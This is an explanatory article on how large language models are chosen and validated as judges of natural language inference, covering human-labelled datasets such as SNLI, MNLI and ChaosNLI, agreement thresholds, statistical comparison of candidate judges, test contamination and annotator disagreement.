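# Language models as judges of natural language inference: how judges are chosen and how reliable they are

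## What an NLI judge does and what it is measured against

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The premise is the text taken as given, and the hypothesis is the statement to check against it. The label is entailment if the premise supports the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if it does neither. Computer scientists created the task to test how well machines understand language. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), the task began in 2005 as a yes-or-no question, and the fourth in a series of public contests introduced the three labels in 2008.

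Large language models now do NLI well enough that researchers use them as judges, which score what other models write by giving it NLI labels. The scores are only as reliable as the labels, so researchers need to check the labels first. They usually do this by measuring how often the model picks the label that most human annotators picked.

### What "follows from" means

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) includes an easy pair. The premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport." All five annotators labelled it entailment. The order of the two texts matters. If they are swapped, the label becomes neutral, because men who are playing a sport may be playing tennis.

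Strictly speaking, the hypothesis does not follow even in the original order, since the males could be boys. A premise strictly entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true, with the meanings of the words held fixed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this semantic entailment and give the example that "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight." They distinguish it from formal entailment, which is narrower and depends only on sentence structure. For example, "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever the two adjectives mean.

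Most NLI research uses a looser standard. *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for a contest run by the US standards agency NIST, gives the usual definition, which is that a text entails a hypothesis if a human reader would typically infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true." The definition assumes ordinary background knowledge and an ordinary grasp of the language. Under it, the soccer pair counts as entailment, but so do some inferences that are not logically valid. For example, most readers of "Some students managed to pass the exam" infer that some students failed, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had passed. For this reason, *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates explicit entailments, which follow from the wording and grammar of the premise, from implied ones, which also depend on something else, such as world knowledge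 or a sense of how people talk.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the common-sense standard "entailment by democracy." They accept it for the study of everyday language, but point out that it provides no norm for telling a correct inference from a popular one, so a model could do well by copying common human mistakes. The standard suits checking whether a summary would mislead its readers, since that depends on what readers would infer, but checking a proof requires the strict reading, which the judges described here do not offer.

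People disagree even on the common-sense reading. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, cite a pair with the premise "The National Football League semifinals are set" and the hypothesis "They were unable to disclose when the dates would be set." Of 100 annotators, 70 called this a contradiction and 30 chose another label. The disagreement could come from the word "set" in the premise. If it covers the dates, the hypothesis looks false. If it means only that the last teams have qualified, the dates may still be open, and the premise gives little information about them.

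Chan and colleagues follow an established convention that two sentences contradict each other when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. This leaves open whether the sentences are about the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other if they refer to the same boat but are neutral if they refer to different boats. Always assuming that both sentences describe the same event leads to absurd results, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict one about someone having a sandwich for lunch. Bowman and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by having both sentences describe the same photograph.

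The neutral label covers every pair that is neither entailment nor contradiction. According to *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026), it includes pairs on unrelated subjects, pairs whose hypothesis is more specific than the premise, and pairs in which something about the context of use blocks the inference. Annotators agree less on neutral than on the other two labels. Bowman and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

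### From test-taker to judge

An NLI test scores the labels a model gives, but when the same model works as a judge, researchers use its labels to measure something else. They can check a summary by testing whether the source document entails each sentence of it. They can also group a chatbot's answers by meaning, putting two answers together when each entails the other.

Chan and colleagues use judges to score explanations. They give a model two statements that seem to conflict and ask it for one sentence that reconciles them. "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday," for instance, fit together if Cassie has to fetch coffee for her coworkers. A judge then decides whether the explanation worked. Write *p* for the premise, *h* for the hypothesis, *e* for the explanation, and *M*(*x*, *y*) for the label that the judge gives to *y* when *x* is the premise. The starting point is a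 pair for which *M*(*p*, *h*) = contradiction. The explanation succeeds if two things hold:

- *M*(*p* + *e*, *h*) = entailment, so that the premise and the explanation together support the hypothesis;
- *M*(*p*, *e*) ≠ contradiction, so that the explanation does not clash with the premise.

The first version of the study also required *M*(*e*, *p*) ≠ contradiction. In principle, the order of *e* and *p* should not affect whether they contradict each other, but it can affect a real judge's answer.

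In one of their items, the premise says that a group of cave dwellers cooked all their food in a single large clay pot, and the hypothesis mentions multiple pots. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol explained that the pot wore out and the group replaced it several times. The judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, counted this as a success. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model from Alibaba, wrote that the pot was probably communal and that nobody used individual pots. The judge counted this as a failure because it agrees with the premise but does not support the hypothesis. Across 13 models, each run in two modes, success rates ranged from about 11% to 63%.

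Those percentages are meant to describe the models that wrote the explanations, but each is a count of Gemma's labels. If Gemma labels too many pairs as entailment, every model looks better than it is, and if it mislabels one style of explanation, the ranking changes. Newly written explanations have no reference labels that would reveal these errors. Chan and colleagues deliberately chose to use a model as judge because they regard human NLI labels as noisy and open to personal interpretation, and they prefer verdicts that are cheap and repeatable. But they still selected their judges, nine in the first version and one in the later version, by agreement with human labels.

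Many current models can judge either in thinking mode, where they write out reasoning before answering, or in non-thinking mode, where they answer at once. Some developers build both modes into one model, and others release a separate variant for each. When Qwen3.5-2B was asked to reconcile two statements about the price of newspaper inserts, it gave a one-sentence explanation in both modes, but it produced 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) in non-thinking mode and 4,984 in thinking mode. An NLI verdict is only one word, but a model can likewise reason at length before giving it. The labels can differ between modes, so a researcher choosing a judge has to test each mode as a separate candidate.

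### The human labels

Chan and colleagues tested their candidates against labels that derive from two large collections. Bowman and colleagues built the first, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), from photo captions. They showed a worker a caption and asked for three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. They then collected four more labels for about a tenth of the 570,152 caption pairs, so each of these pairs had five labels, including the writer's own. A label with at least three of the five votes became the official one. All five annotators agreed on 58.3% of these pairs, and no label reached three votes on 2% of them.

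Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure on ten genres of American English, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls. Their collection, MultiNLI (or MNLI), holds 433,000 pairs. The texts are far more varied than captions, but agreement was almost the same, with unanimous labels on 58.2% of the pairs.

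Five labels are too few to show how divided people are about an item. A three-to-two split could come from a population that is evenly divided, or from one that strongly favours the label that got two votes. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, therefore collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 existing items and named the resulting dataset ChaosNLI. Because they wanted to study disagreement, they took from SNLI and MNLI only development-set items (those set aside for checking models) on which exactly three of the five original annotators had chosen the official label. The remaining items come from abductive inference, a different task in which the annotator is given a beginning and an ending and chooses which of two events more likely led from one to the other. For that task, they relabelled the whole development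 set, whether or not the items were contested.

| Part of ChaosNLI | Items | Selection | Old labels per item | New majority differs from old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | three-to-two splits only | 5 | 24.97% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | three-to-two splits only | 5 | 31.77% |
| Abductive | 1,532 | whole development set | 1 | 10.64% |

On nearly a third of the relabelled MNLI items, a larger crowd preferred a different label from the official one. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Workers on the SNLI and MNLI parts had to pass an entry test, which 39.9% failed. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check with a known answer, and anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% had to stop. The selection of items matters a great deal. The relabelled items make up about 15% of the SNLI development set and 16% of the MNLI one, and their labels were the least certain. The changes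 that Nie and colleagues found affect 3.78% and 5.08% of the full sets, respectively, each of which has roughly 10,000 items. For the same reason, a judge's accuracy on ChaosNLI is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary pairs, most of which are easier.

One of the changed items shows a woman on a bench wearing headphones, with the hypothesis that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators said entailment. Of the later hundred, 93 said neutral and 7 said entailment. The wording of the instructions probably matters here, because the annotators and the judge are asked slightly different questions. Nie and colleagues told their annotators to choose entailment when the statement was "definitely correct," and a person can wear headphones without listening to music. Chan and colleagues' prompt for the judge sets a lower bar, that the hypothesis is "most likely true given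 the premise." A judge that took this literally could reasonably answer entailment for the woman on the bench, and the test would mark it wrong.

A test can use the hundred labels on each item in two ways. The label distribution is the share of annotators who chose each label. The majority label is the one with the most votes, even if fewer than half of the annotators chose it. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, gives an item whose premise mentions boats with experienced pilots and whose hypothesis says that such pilots are lacking. It received 7 votes for entailment, 45 for neutral and 48 for contradiction, so the majority label would have changed if two voters had moved from contradiction to neutral. Choi also found that the top labels tied on 28 of the 3,113 items from SNLI and MNLI, and these items have no majority label without a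 rule for breaking ties.

Judge accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's label matches the majority label. On the boat item, a judge that answers contradiction gets full credit and one that answers neutral gets none, just as if the vote had been 100 to 0. The MNLI part has 741 items with an entailment majority, 583 with a neutral majority and 275 with a contradiction majority. Chan and colleagues drew their conflicting statements from those 275. On average, 62% of annotators chose contradiction on these items, and they were never unanimous.

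These counts also give a floor for accuracy. A program that always answered entailment would be right on 741 of the 1,599 MNLI items, or 46.34%. To measure human agreement, Nie and colleagues had a separate group of annotators give 100 new labels to each of 200 sampled items, as many per item as the first group gave. The two groups' majority labels matched on 86% of the MNLI sample. The models of 2020 were closer to the floor than to this human figure. Nie and colleagues trained nine of them on more than 900,000 labelled pairs from SNLI and MNLI, and the best, RoBERTa-large, reached 63.54% on the MNLI items. The strongest candidate judge in Chan and colleagues' later version scores more than eleven points higher.

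## Choosing a judge by its accuracy on the majority label

Gemma-4-31B-it gave the majority label on 75.05% of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI and became the only judge in the later version. To choose it, Chan and colleagues gathered candidate models and a set of labelled items, gave every candidate the same prompt, turned each answer into a label, counted the matches with the majority label, and kept the model with the most matches. Each step involves a decision that can change which model is chosen or how accurate it appears.

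### The steps

In both versions, the candidate judges were the same models whose explanations the researchers wanted to score. This saves work, but the chosen judge also scores its own explanations. Chan and colleagues used the 1,599 labelled items from MNLI, which they preferred because each has 100 labels and the conflicting statements in their main experiment come from the same dataset.

Every candidate gets the same instructions, and only the premise and hypothesis change. In the nine-judge version by Chan and colleagues, the prompt defines the three labels and asks for a one-word final answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on ChaosNLI with a shorter prompt that names the labels without defining them. Only one of these models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, was also a candidate in the nine-judge version. Settings can also affect accuracy, especially the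 temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. At temperature 0 a model always takes the most likely word, so its labels are close to repeatable. Kohli used 0 for every model, while Chan and colleagues used 0 for non-thinking candidates and 0.6 for thinking ones, whose scores could differ slightly if rerun. A researcher who changes the model, prompt or settings after measuring a judge's accuracy therefore no longer knows how accurate the judge is.

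A program then has to turn each answer into a label. Kohli reports that it failed on 28 answers, fewer than one in a thousand, 21 of them from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Kohli gave each of these a random label, using a fixed rule so that a rerun would produce the same result. A random label is right about a third of the time. Counting these answers as wrong would be harsher, and leaving them out would mean scoring candidates on different items. The choice hardly matters with so few failures, but it could for a small model that often answers in the wrong format. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, avoided the problem by offering lettered options and taking the letter the model gave the highest probability. This only works if the developer lets researchers see the probabilities.

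Scoring needs a little notation. For item *i*, let *y*ᵢ be the majority label and *w*ᵢ the share of annotators who chose it. The agreement threshold *t* is the smallest share that lets an item into the test. If *S*ₜ is the set of items with *w*ᵢ ≥ *t*, and |*S*ₜ| is the number of items in that set, then the accuracy of judge *M* is

*A*(*t*) = (1 / |*S*ₜ|) × Σ 1[*M*(*p*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ]

The sum runs over the items in *S*ₜ, and the square bracket equals 1 if the judge's label matches the majority label and 0 otherwise. Any value of *t* from 0 up to a third keeps every item, because the most popular of three labels always has at least a third of the votes.

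Items with tied top labels can enter the test only if *t* is 0.5 or lower. Kohli traced the dataset's official label for these items to the order in which a program had stored the votes. Switching all of them to the other tied label changed the accuracy of Kohli's combined panel by at most 0.7 percentage points.

### Nine judges, then one

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Chan and colleagues tested 18 models on all 1,599 items and kept nine, whose accuracies ranged from 57.72% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to 71.36% for Qwen3-32B.

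The researchers chose the nine judges mainly by mode, keeping only models that answer without thinking. Among these, they used accuracy only to remove the weakest, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, which were also the two smallest and had scored 52.47% and 51.34%. They excluded OpenAI's gpt-5-mini because they had run it in thinking mode, even though it scored 66.29%, higher than six of the nine judges. They may have preferred non-thinking models for repeatability, since those ran at temperature 0.

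The accuracy required of judges was low. A judge with 57.72% accuracy disagrees with the majority label on more than two items in five, and four of the nine judges scored below the 63.54% that RoBERTa-large had reached in 2020. A weak judge can still be useful for seeing how much verdicts vary between judges, which was part of the reason for using nine.

A revision scored the same nine judges at *t* = 0.8, counting only items on whose label at least 80% of annotators had agreed. Their accuracies now ranged from 71.97% to 93.08%. The judges were no better than before, but the test now excluded the items annotators had disagreed on most.

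The later version, from October 2026, tested 13 newer models, again at *t* = 0.8, and kept only the most accurate, Gemma-4-31B-it. Gemma scored 94.46%, compared with 93.08% at the same threshold for Qwen3-32B, the best judge in March. On all items, Gemma scored 75.05% and Qwen3-32B scored 71.36%. Comparing Gemma's 94.46% with Qwen3-32B's 71.36% would suggest a misleading improvement of 23 points, because the first score is at *t* = 0.8 and the second is on all items. Even comparisons at the same threshold are rough, because the wording of the prompt changed between the versions.

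### How the threshold changes the score

Chan and colleagues published Gemma's accuracy at four thresholds. The item counts in the following table are calculated. Accuracy is a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of items, so only some item counts can produce a given score. The smallest counts that fit the published scores at the three higher thresholds are 580, 289 and 57.

| Agreement threshold | Items (calculated above 0) | Correct (calculated) | Accuracy | Standard error (points) |
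|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,599 | 1,200 | 75.05% | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 580 | 529 | 91.21% | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 289 | 273 | 94.46% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 57 | 57 | 100% | see below |

Another study supports these counts. In Kohli's sample of 1,000 MNLI items, at least 80% of annotators agreed on 179 items (17.9%), which is close to the calculated 289 of 1,599 (18.1%).

Subtracting each row from the one above gives Gemma's accuracy at each level of agreement. It was right on 66% of the 1,019 items with less than 70% agreement, 88% of the 291 items between 70% and 80%, 93% of the 232 items between 80% and 90%, and all 57 items above 90%. Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models of 2020, whose accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least.

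Raising the threshold makes a mismatch more likely to be the judge's error, because it removes close votes such as the 48 to 45 on the boat item. But *t* = 0.8 discards 82% of the items, including most of the hard ones. The cutoff is also imprecise because the 100 annotators are only a sample. If 78% of all possible annotators would choose a label, 80 or more in a random group of 100 would choose it about a third of the time.

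At *t* = 0.9, the test is too easy to distinguish good candidates from each other. Four of the 13 models in the later version got every item right. A score of 100% is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, since a judge that is right 95% of the time would get all 57 items right in about one test in 19.

Not every candidate improves as the threshold rises. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 55.34% at *t* = 0.7 to 45.61% at *t* = 0.9, though chance could account for much of that drop because there were only 57 items at the higher threshold. Still, a candidate that does no better on items people find clear is probably not judging them the way people do, which is a good reason to exclude it whatever its overall score.

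### Whether the winner is better than the runners-up

At *t* = 0.8, Gemma got 273 of the 289 items right, and three other models got 269. A lead of four items could easily come from the choice of items. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how far a score would typically move if the researcher drew a new set of items of the same kind. For an accuracy *A* on *n* items, it is

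√(*A*(1 − *A*) / *n*)

With *A* = 0.9446 and *n* = 289, this gives 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. Wilson's method, which suits scores near 100%, gives a 95% confidence interval for Gemma's accuracy of about 91.2% to 96.6%. The runners-up scored 93.08%, which is well inside that interval.

Checking whether intervals overlap is a crude way to compare two judges that labelled the same items. Items that both judges got right or both got wrong don't show which judge is better, so McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one of them got right. Let *b* be the number that only Gemma got right and *c* the number that only the runner-up got right. If the two judges are equally good, each of these items is like a fair coin toss, and the test calculates the probability that *b* + *c* tosses would split at least as unevenly as *b* and *c* did.

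The published scores give the difference, *b* − *c* = 4, but not *b* and *c* themselves. The result most favourable to Gemma is *b* = 4 and *c* = 0, where it got right everything the runner-up did and four more items. Four coin tosses all land on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which is above 0.05, the customary limit for calling a difference statistically significant. The evidence is weaker if the runner-up also got some items right that Gemma got wrong. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 6, the probability of a split at least this uneven is 0.45, and if the two judges had no mistakes in common it would be about 0.6. So whatever the overlap was, the scores on these 289 items cannot establish that Gemma is the better judge.

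If the true difference in accuracy between the two judges is the observed 1.4 points, and exactly one of them is right on 5% of items, a researcher would need about 2,000 items with at least 80% annotator agreement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is seven times as many such items as the MNLI part of ChaosNLI contains.

Gemma is still a reasonable choice despite the near-tie. If four candidates are about equally accurate, picking a slightly worse one makes little difference, and the researcher can reasonably decide on price or on whether the model's weights are public. Chan and colleagues also repeated their main experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and 24 of the 26 success rates stayed within the 95% confidence intervals of the originals. But the test does not show that Gemma is the most accurate of the 13, and a different sample of items could well have put another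 model first.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The winner's score also tends to overstate its true accuracy, because the same items are used to choose the judge and to measure it. Each candidate's score reflects its true accuracy plus some good or bad luck with the items. This luck roughly cancels out across all candidates, but the candidate with the highest score is more likely than the others to have had good luck.

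If four judges each had a true accuracy of 93.4% and made their errors independently, the highest of their scores on 289 items would on average be about 1.5 points above their true accuracy. With 13 such judges, the gap would be about 2.4 points. Real judges tend to get the same items wrong, which makes the gap smaller but does not eliminate it. The four best candidates in the later version averaged 93.4%, and Gemma was one point above that average, a lead that four equally good judges could easily produce by chance.

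The remedy is to choose the judge on one set of items and measure its accuracy on another. A researcher could split the 289 items in half at random, pick the most accurate judge on the first half, and report its accuracy on the second. This estimate would be less precise, with a standard error of about 1.9 points on 145 items. Repeating the split many times and averaging the results recovers some of the precision.

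The same bias affects comparisons between single judges and panels. Kohli compared a panel of nine, which scored 72.0% on the 1,000 MNLI items, with its best member, Qwen3-32B, which scored 71.8%. Kohli identified the best member from its score on those same items, but did not choose the panel's score as the highest of several, so the comparison slightly favours the single judge. Kohli notes that finding the best judge requires the human labels, which a researcher scoring new text would not have.

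### Baselines and accuracy by class

An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the score from always answering entailment, which is 46.34% on the full 1,599 items. Kohli's sample contains 476 entailment items, 359 neutral ones and 165 contradictions, so always answering entailment scores 47.6% there. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest candidate in the later version of Chan and colleagues' study, scored 43.03% on the full set, which is lower than always answering entailment would have scored.

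The constant answer gets 53.66% of the items wrong. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the weakest of the nine judges in March, made 21% fewer errors than that, and Gemma made 54% fewer. These figures apply only to the full set. The mix of the three labels may differ among items with high agreement, so a researcher who sets an agreement threshold has to recalculate the floor for the items that remain.

When classes are unequal, a judge can also score well overall while failing on the label that matters most. A judge that labeled every entailment and neutral item correctly but never answered "contradiction" would score 82.8% on the 1,599 items, well above Gemma. It would be useless for scoring explanations that reconcile conflicting statements, because it would never detect a conflict between the statements or between an explanation and its premise.

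For this reason, a researcher should also compute accuracy separately for each majority label, which is called recall. Gemma labelled 195 of the 275 contradiction items as contradictions (70.9%) and was right on 1,005 of the 1,324 items in the other two classes (75.9%). GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower overall accuracy but recognised 206 of the contradictions (74.9%). Chan and colleagues scored explanations only for pairs that the judge had called contradictory, so choosing Gemma left them with 195 pairs instead of the 206 they would have had with GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaging the three recalls gives balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally. On this measure, the score of a judge that always gives the same answer falls to 33.3%, and that of the imaginary judge that never answers contradiction falls to 66.7%.

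A judge can also get high recall on a label by overusing it. Kohli found 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong. On 26 of them, the judges answered contradiction where most annotators had chosen neutral or entailment. Only 16.5% of the items in the sample are contradictions, so the judges seem to share a bias towards that label. Most of the 51 items had also divided the annotators, so the bias may be weaker on clear cases.

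Which errors matter most depends on how the researcher will use the judge. When it scores explanations, too many entailment labels raise the success rates and too many contradiction labels lower them. Overall accuracy counts these errors equally. A researcher who knows which error is more harmful can choose the judge that makes it less often. However, the full set has only 275 contradictions, and fewer above any threshold, so the error rates for single classes are less certain than overall accuracy.

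### Whether the models had seen the test items

The MNLI items have been public since 2017 and the ChaosNLI labels since 2020, so any candidate's training data could include them, whether or not its developers intended it. A model that had memorized the answers would score higher on the test than on newly written explanations, and it could score higher than a better judge that had not been trained on the items.

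Researchers call this contamination. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes training data that contain only the test texts from training data that also contain their labels. Contamination with labels is usually more serious because the model can memorise the answers, but familiarity with the texts alone may also help the model.

Madaan and colleagues tested whether contamination raises scores on MNLI and SNLI. They trained two models from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. For each test item, they computed the share of its tokens that belonged to a run of eight tokens also found in the training data. They then compared accuracy on all items with accuracy on items whose overlap was below a given limit. If the models had benefited from overlap, accuracy on all items would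 have been higher. Large parts of both datasets overlapped with the training data, but the accuracies were almost the same. The researchers suspect that most of the overlap is in the premises, which come from texts that were already public.

This is reassuring but does not settle the question for today's judges. The smaller model never rose above chance on MNLI or SNLI, so the finding rests mainly on the larger one. Both were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, and developers may use labelled NLI pairs in that later training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), any check of this kind can also flag harmless items and miss contaminated ones.

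*MEGAVERSE* (2023) had earlier reported a more worrying result, that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 were both highly contaminated with XNLI, a multilingual NLI dataset. Since outsiders could not inspect the training data, the researchers had each model write three altered versions of a test item and then tested whether it could pick out the original. Success suggests that the model has seen the text before. It does not show that the model remembers the label or scores higher as a result, so the finding is compatible with that of Madaan and colleagues.

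ChaosNLI makes it harder for a judge to score well by memorising MNLI labels. Nie and colleagues' larger crowd changed nearly a third of those labels, so a model that only repeated the official ones would score about 68%. Gemma scored 75.05%, which is more than it could get from memorised labels alone. Six of the nine judges in the March version scored below 68%, so memorisation could explain their scores, although nothing shows that it does. The protection is probably weaker at *t* = 0.8, because the old and new labels are more likely to match where a large majority of annotators agree.

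Researchers can look for signs of memorising by scoring a candidate against both the old MNLI labels and the new ChaosNLI majority labels. RoBERTa-large matched 67.42% of the old labels on these items and 63.54% of the new ones. It had trained on other MNLI items but not on these, so a higher score on the old labels can also come from learning how MNLI's annotators tend to label. A higher score on the new labels is easier to interpret. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI answers by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found some that disagreed with the official label but agreed with the ChaosNLI majority, which would not happen if the model were reciting MNLI's labels. They also found cases of the reverse.

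A candidate may still have memorised the ChaosNLI labels themselves, in which case it could score 100% at any threshold. Madaan and colleagues tested for overlap with the original datasets but not with the later votes. The surest check is to collect a few hundred new pairs, have many people label them, and score the leading candidates before publishing the pairs. The new pairs could also provide the unbiased accuracy figure that the selection test cannot.

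## When annotators disagree: the limits of the majority label

A judge loses a point whenever its label differs from the majority label. But on 82% of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI, more than a fifth of the annotators also chose a label other than the majority one. Kohli concedes that on the most divided items, the majority label may only show which answer was more popular, not which was correct. How strongly a mismatch suggests that the judge is wrong therefore depends on why the annotators disagreed.

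### Why people label the same pair differently

According to Choi, *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) found that noise around a single true label could not explain why annotators disagreed. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked 50 people to judge each item on a graded scale. If noise, the simplest explanation, were the cause, collecting more labels would make the true one stand out. Choi reports that the disagreement instead persisted as they added annotators.

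Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) then listed ten features of language that can lead readers to different labels. They drew up the list without asking the annotators. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) therefore had people explain their labels on 122 MNLI items. The explanations largely matched the list. The most common causes were uncertain inferences about what is likely and unclear word meanings.

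One of their items shows how ambiguous wording divides annotators. The premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of that stance. The labels split 40% entailment, 30% neutral and 30% contradiction. One annotator took "most pundits" to mean a very large following. Another pointed out that "most" could mean two pundits out of three. Others ignored the size of the following and considered whether the air strikes had caused it, and so in effect judged a different claim.

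Annotators can disagree about what a sentence implies even when its wording is clear. In another item, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Contradiction received 65% of the labels and neutral 35%. Annotators drew different inferences, both reasonable and neither stated in the text. One inferred that the speaker probably loves summer, when everything is alive. Another replied that the same person may also complain about the heat.

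Annotators may also disagree when it is unclear whether the two texts refer to the same people or events. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a premise that "he" made his directorial debut in 2009 and a hypothesis that Sabbir Khan made his in 2001. The two conflict if "he" is Khan and are unrelated otherwise. Most NLI datasets avoid the problem by having annotators assume that both texts describe the same people and events. Chen and colleagues found that annotators disagree more on items where this assumption is doubtful.

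Some labels are mistakes. Nie and colleagues measured how often annotators make them by using hidden check items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed. A typical annotator's accuracy on these items levelled off at about 92%, so roughly one label in twelve was wrong even where the answer was clear. A handful of votes for an unpopular label may therefore be mistakes. In one MNLI item, a man sees Adrin cocking a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis says that he saw Adrin preparing to fire. Entailment got 94 votes, neutral 5 and contradiction 1, and the contradiction vote is hard to explain except as a mistake.

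Vote counts alone cannot separate annotation mistakes from minority readings. Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) built the VariErr dataset to separate them for 500 of the MNLI items. As Choi describes it, they added a second round in which they checked the first-round labels and marked each as an error or as genuine variation. This takes much more work than counting votes, and no one has done it for all 1,599 items.

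Most of the disagreement is between people who are each fairly sure of their answer. Jiang and colleagues let annotators choose several labels if they were uncertain, but 83% of responses contained only one. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) asked five annotators to rate their confidence from 1 to 6 on each of 225 SNLI items. Average confidence was 5.39 on items where all five agreed and still 4.67 where they split three to two.

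### What accuracy leaves out

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, illustrate the problem with an item whose three labels have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the annotators' votes. A judge that picks either the second or the third label scores zero, although three times as many annotators chose the second.

The difference adds up over a whole test. Suppose that 1,000 items all have these shares, and that two judges each give the majority label on 700 of them. On the other 300, judge A always gives the second most popular label and judge B the least popular. Both have an accuracy of 70%. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator agrees with the judge is

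- for judge A, 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51;
- for judge B, 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

Two randomly chosen annotators would agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Judge A therefore agrees with annotators slightly more often than they agree with one another, and judge B slightly less often.

### How a single annotator would score

A judge often replaces one hired annotator, so it helps to know how well one annotator would do on the same test. If *w*ᵢ is the share of people who chose the majority label on item *i*, an annotator drawn at random from those people matches that label with probability *w*ᵢ. The annotator's expected accuracy over *n* items is the average of these shares:

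*A*(random annotator) = (1 / *n*) × Σ *w*ᵢ

Chan and colleagues report that this average is 0.62 for the 275 items with a contradiction majority. Gemma-4-31B-it labelled 70.9% of the same items as contradictions, and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 74.9%. Both did better than a typical annotator, and Gemma's 9-point lead over that annotator is unlikely to be luck, since the standard error is about 2.7 points. But every item in the group has the same correct answer, so a judge could also get this result by answering contradiction too readily.

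The full set of 1,599 items does not have this weakness. Chan and colleagues do not give the average share for it, but the item counts worked out earlier for each band of agreement (below 70%, 70% to 79%, 80% to 89%, and 90% or more) put it between 49.2%, if every item had the lowest share its band allows, and 74.8%, if every item had the highest. The midpoints give about 62%.

Gemma scored 75.05%, just above the upper limit, so it matched the majority label more often than the average annotator did. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B scored 43.03% and 48.03%, below the lower limit, so they certainly matched it less often. For most of the other candidates, the limits are too far apart to show whether they did better or worse than the average annotator, though a score in the low 60s is probably close to what one person would get.

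Beating a single annotator is a modest achievement, because people make slips that a model may not make and are marked wrong for defensible minority readings. The 86% match that Nie and colleagues found between two groups of 100 annotators is a much harder standard, because pooling the votes removes most individual slips and unusual readings. Gemma predicts the crowd's answer better than one person does but worse than a second crowd does.

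With few annotators, the formula overstates how well a person would do, because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority. Riedler and colleagues collected five labels per item. Four items were tied, and on the other 221 a random annotator would match the majority about 85% of the time. The figure drops to about 80% if each annotator is compared with the majority of the other four, with half credit for ties. The best model they tested, InternVL3.5-4B, reached 91.4%. However, they had chosen items whose original label was neutral, and up to 190 of the 221 were still neutral after relabelling. A program that always answered neutral could therefore score up to 86%, so these items are a poor test of whether a model judges better than a person.

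### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use it to compare judges with people. If *P*ₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance given how often each rater uses each label, then

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₑ is the product of the two raters' frequencies for each label, summed over all the labels. A judge that gives every item the most common majority label has an accuracy of 46.34% on the full set, but its kappa is 0 because chance would produce the same agreement. To score above 0, a judge has to tell the labels apart.

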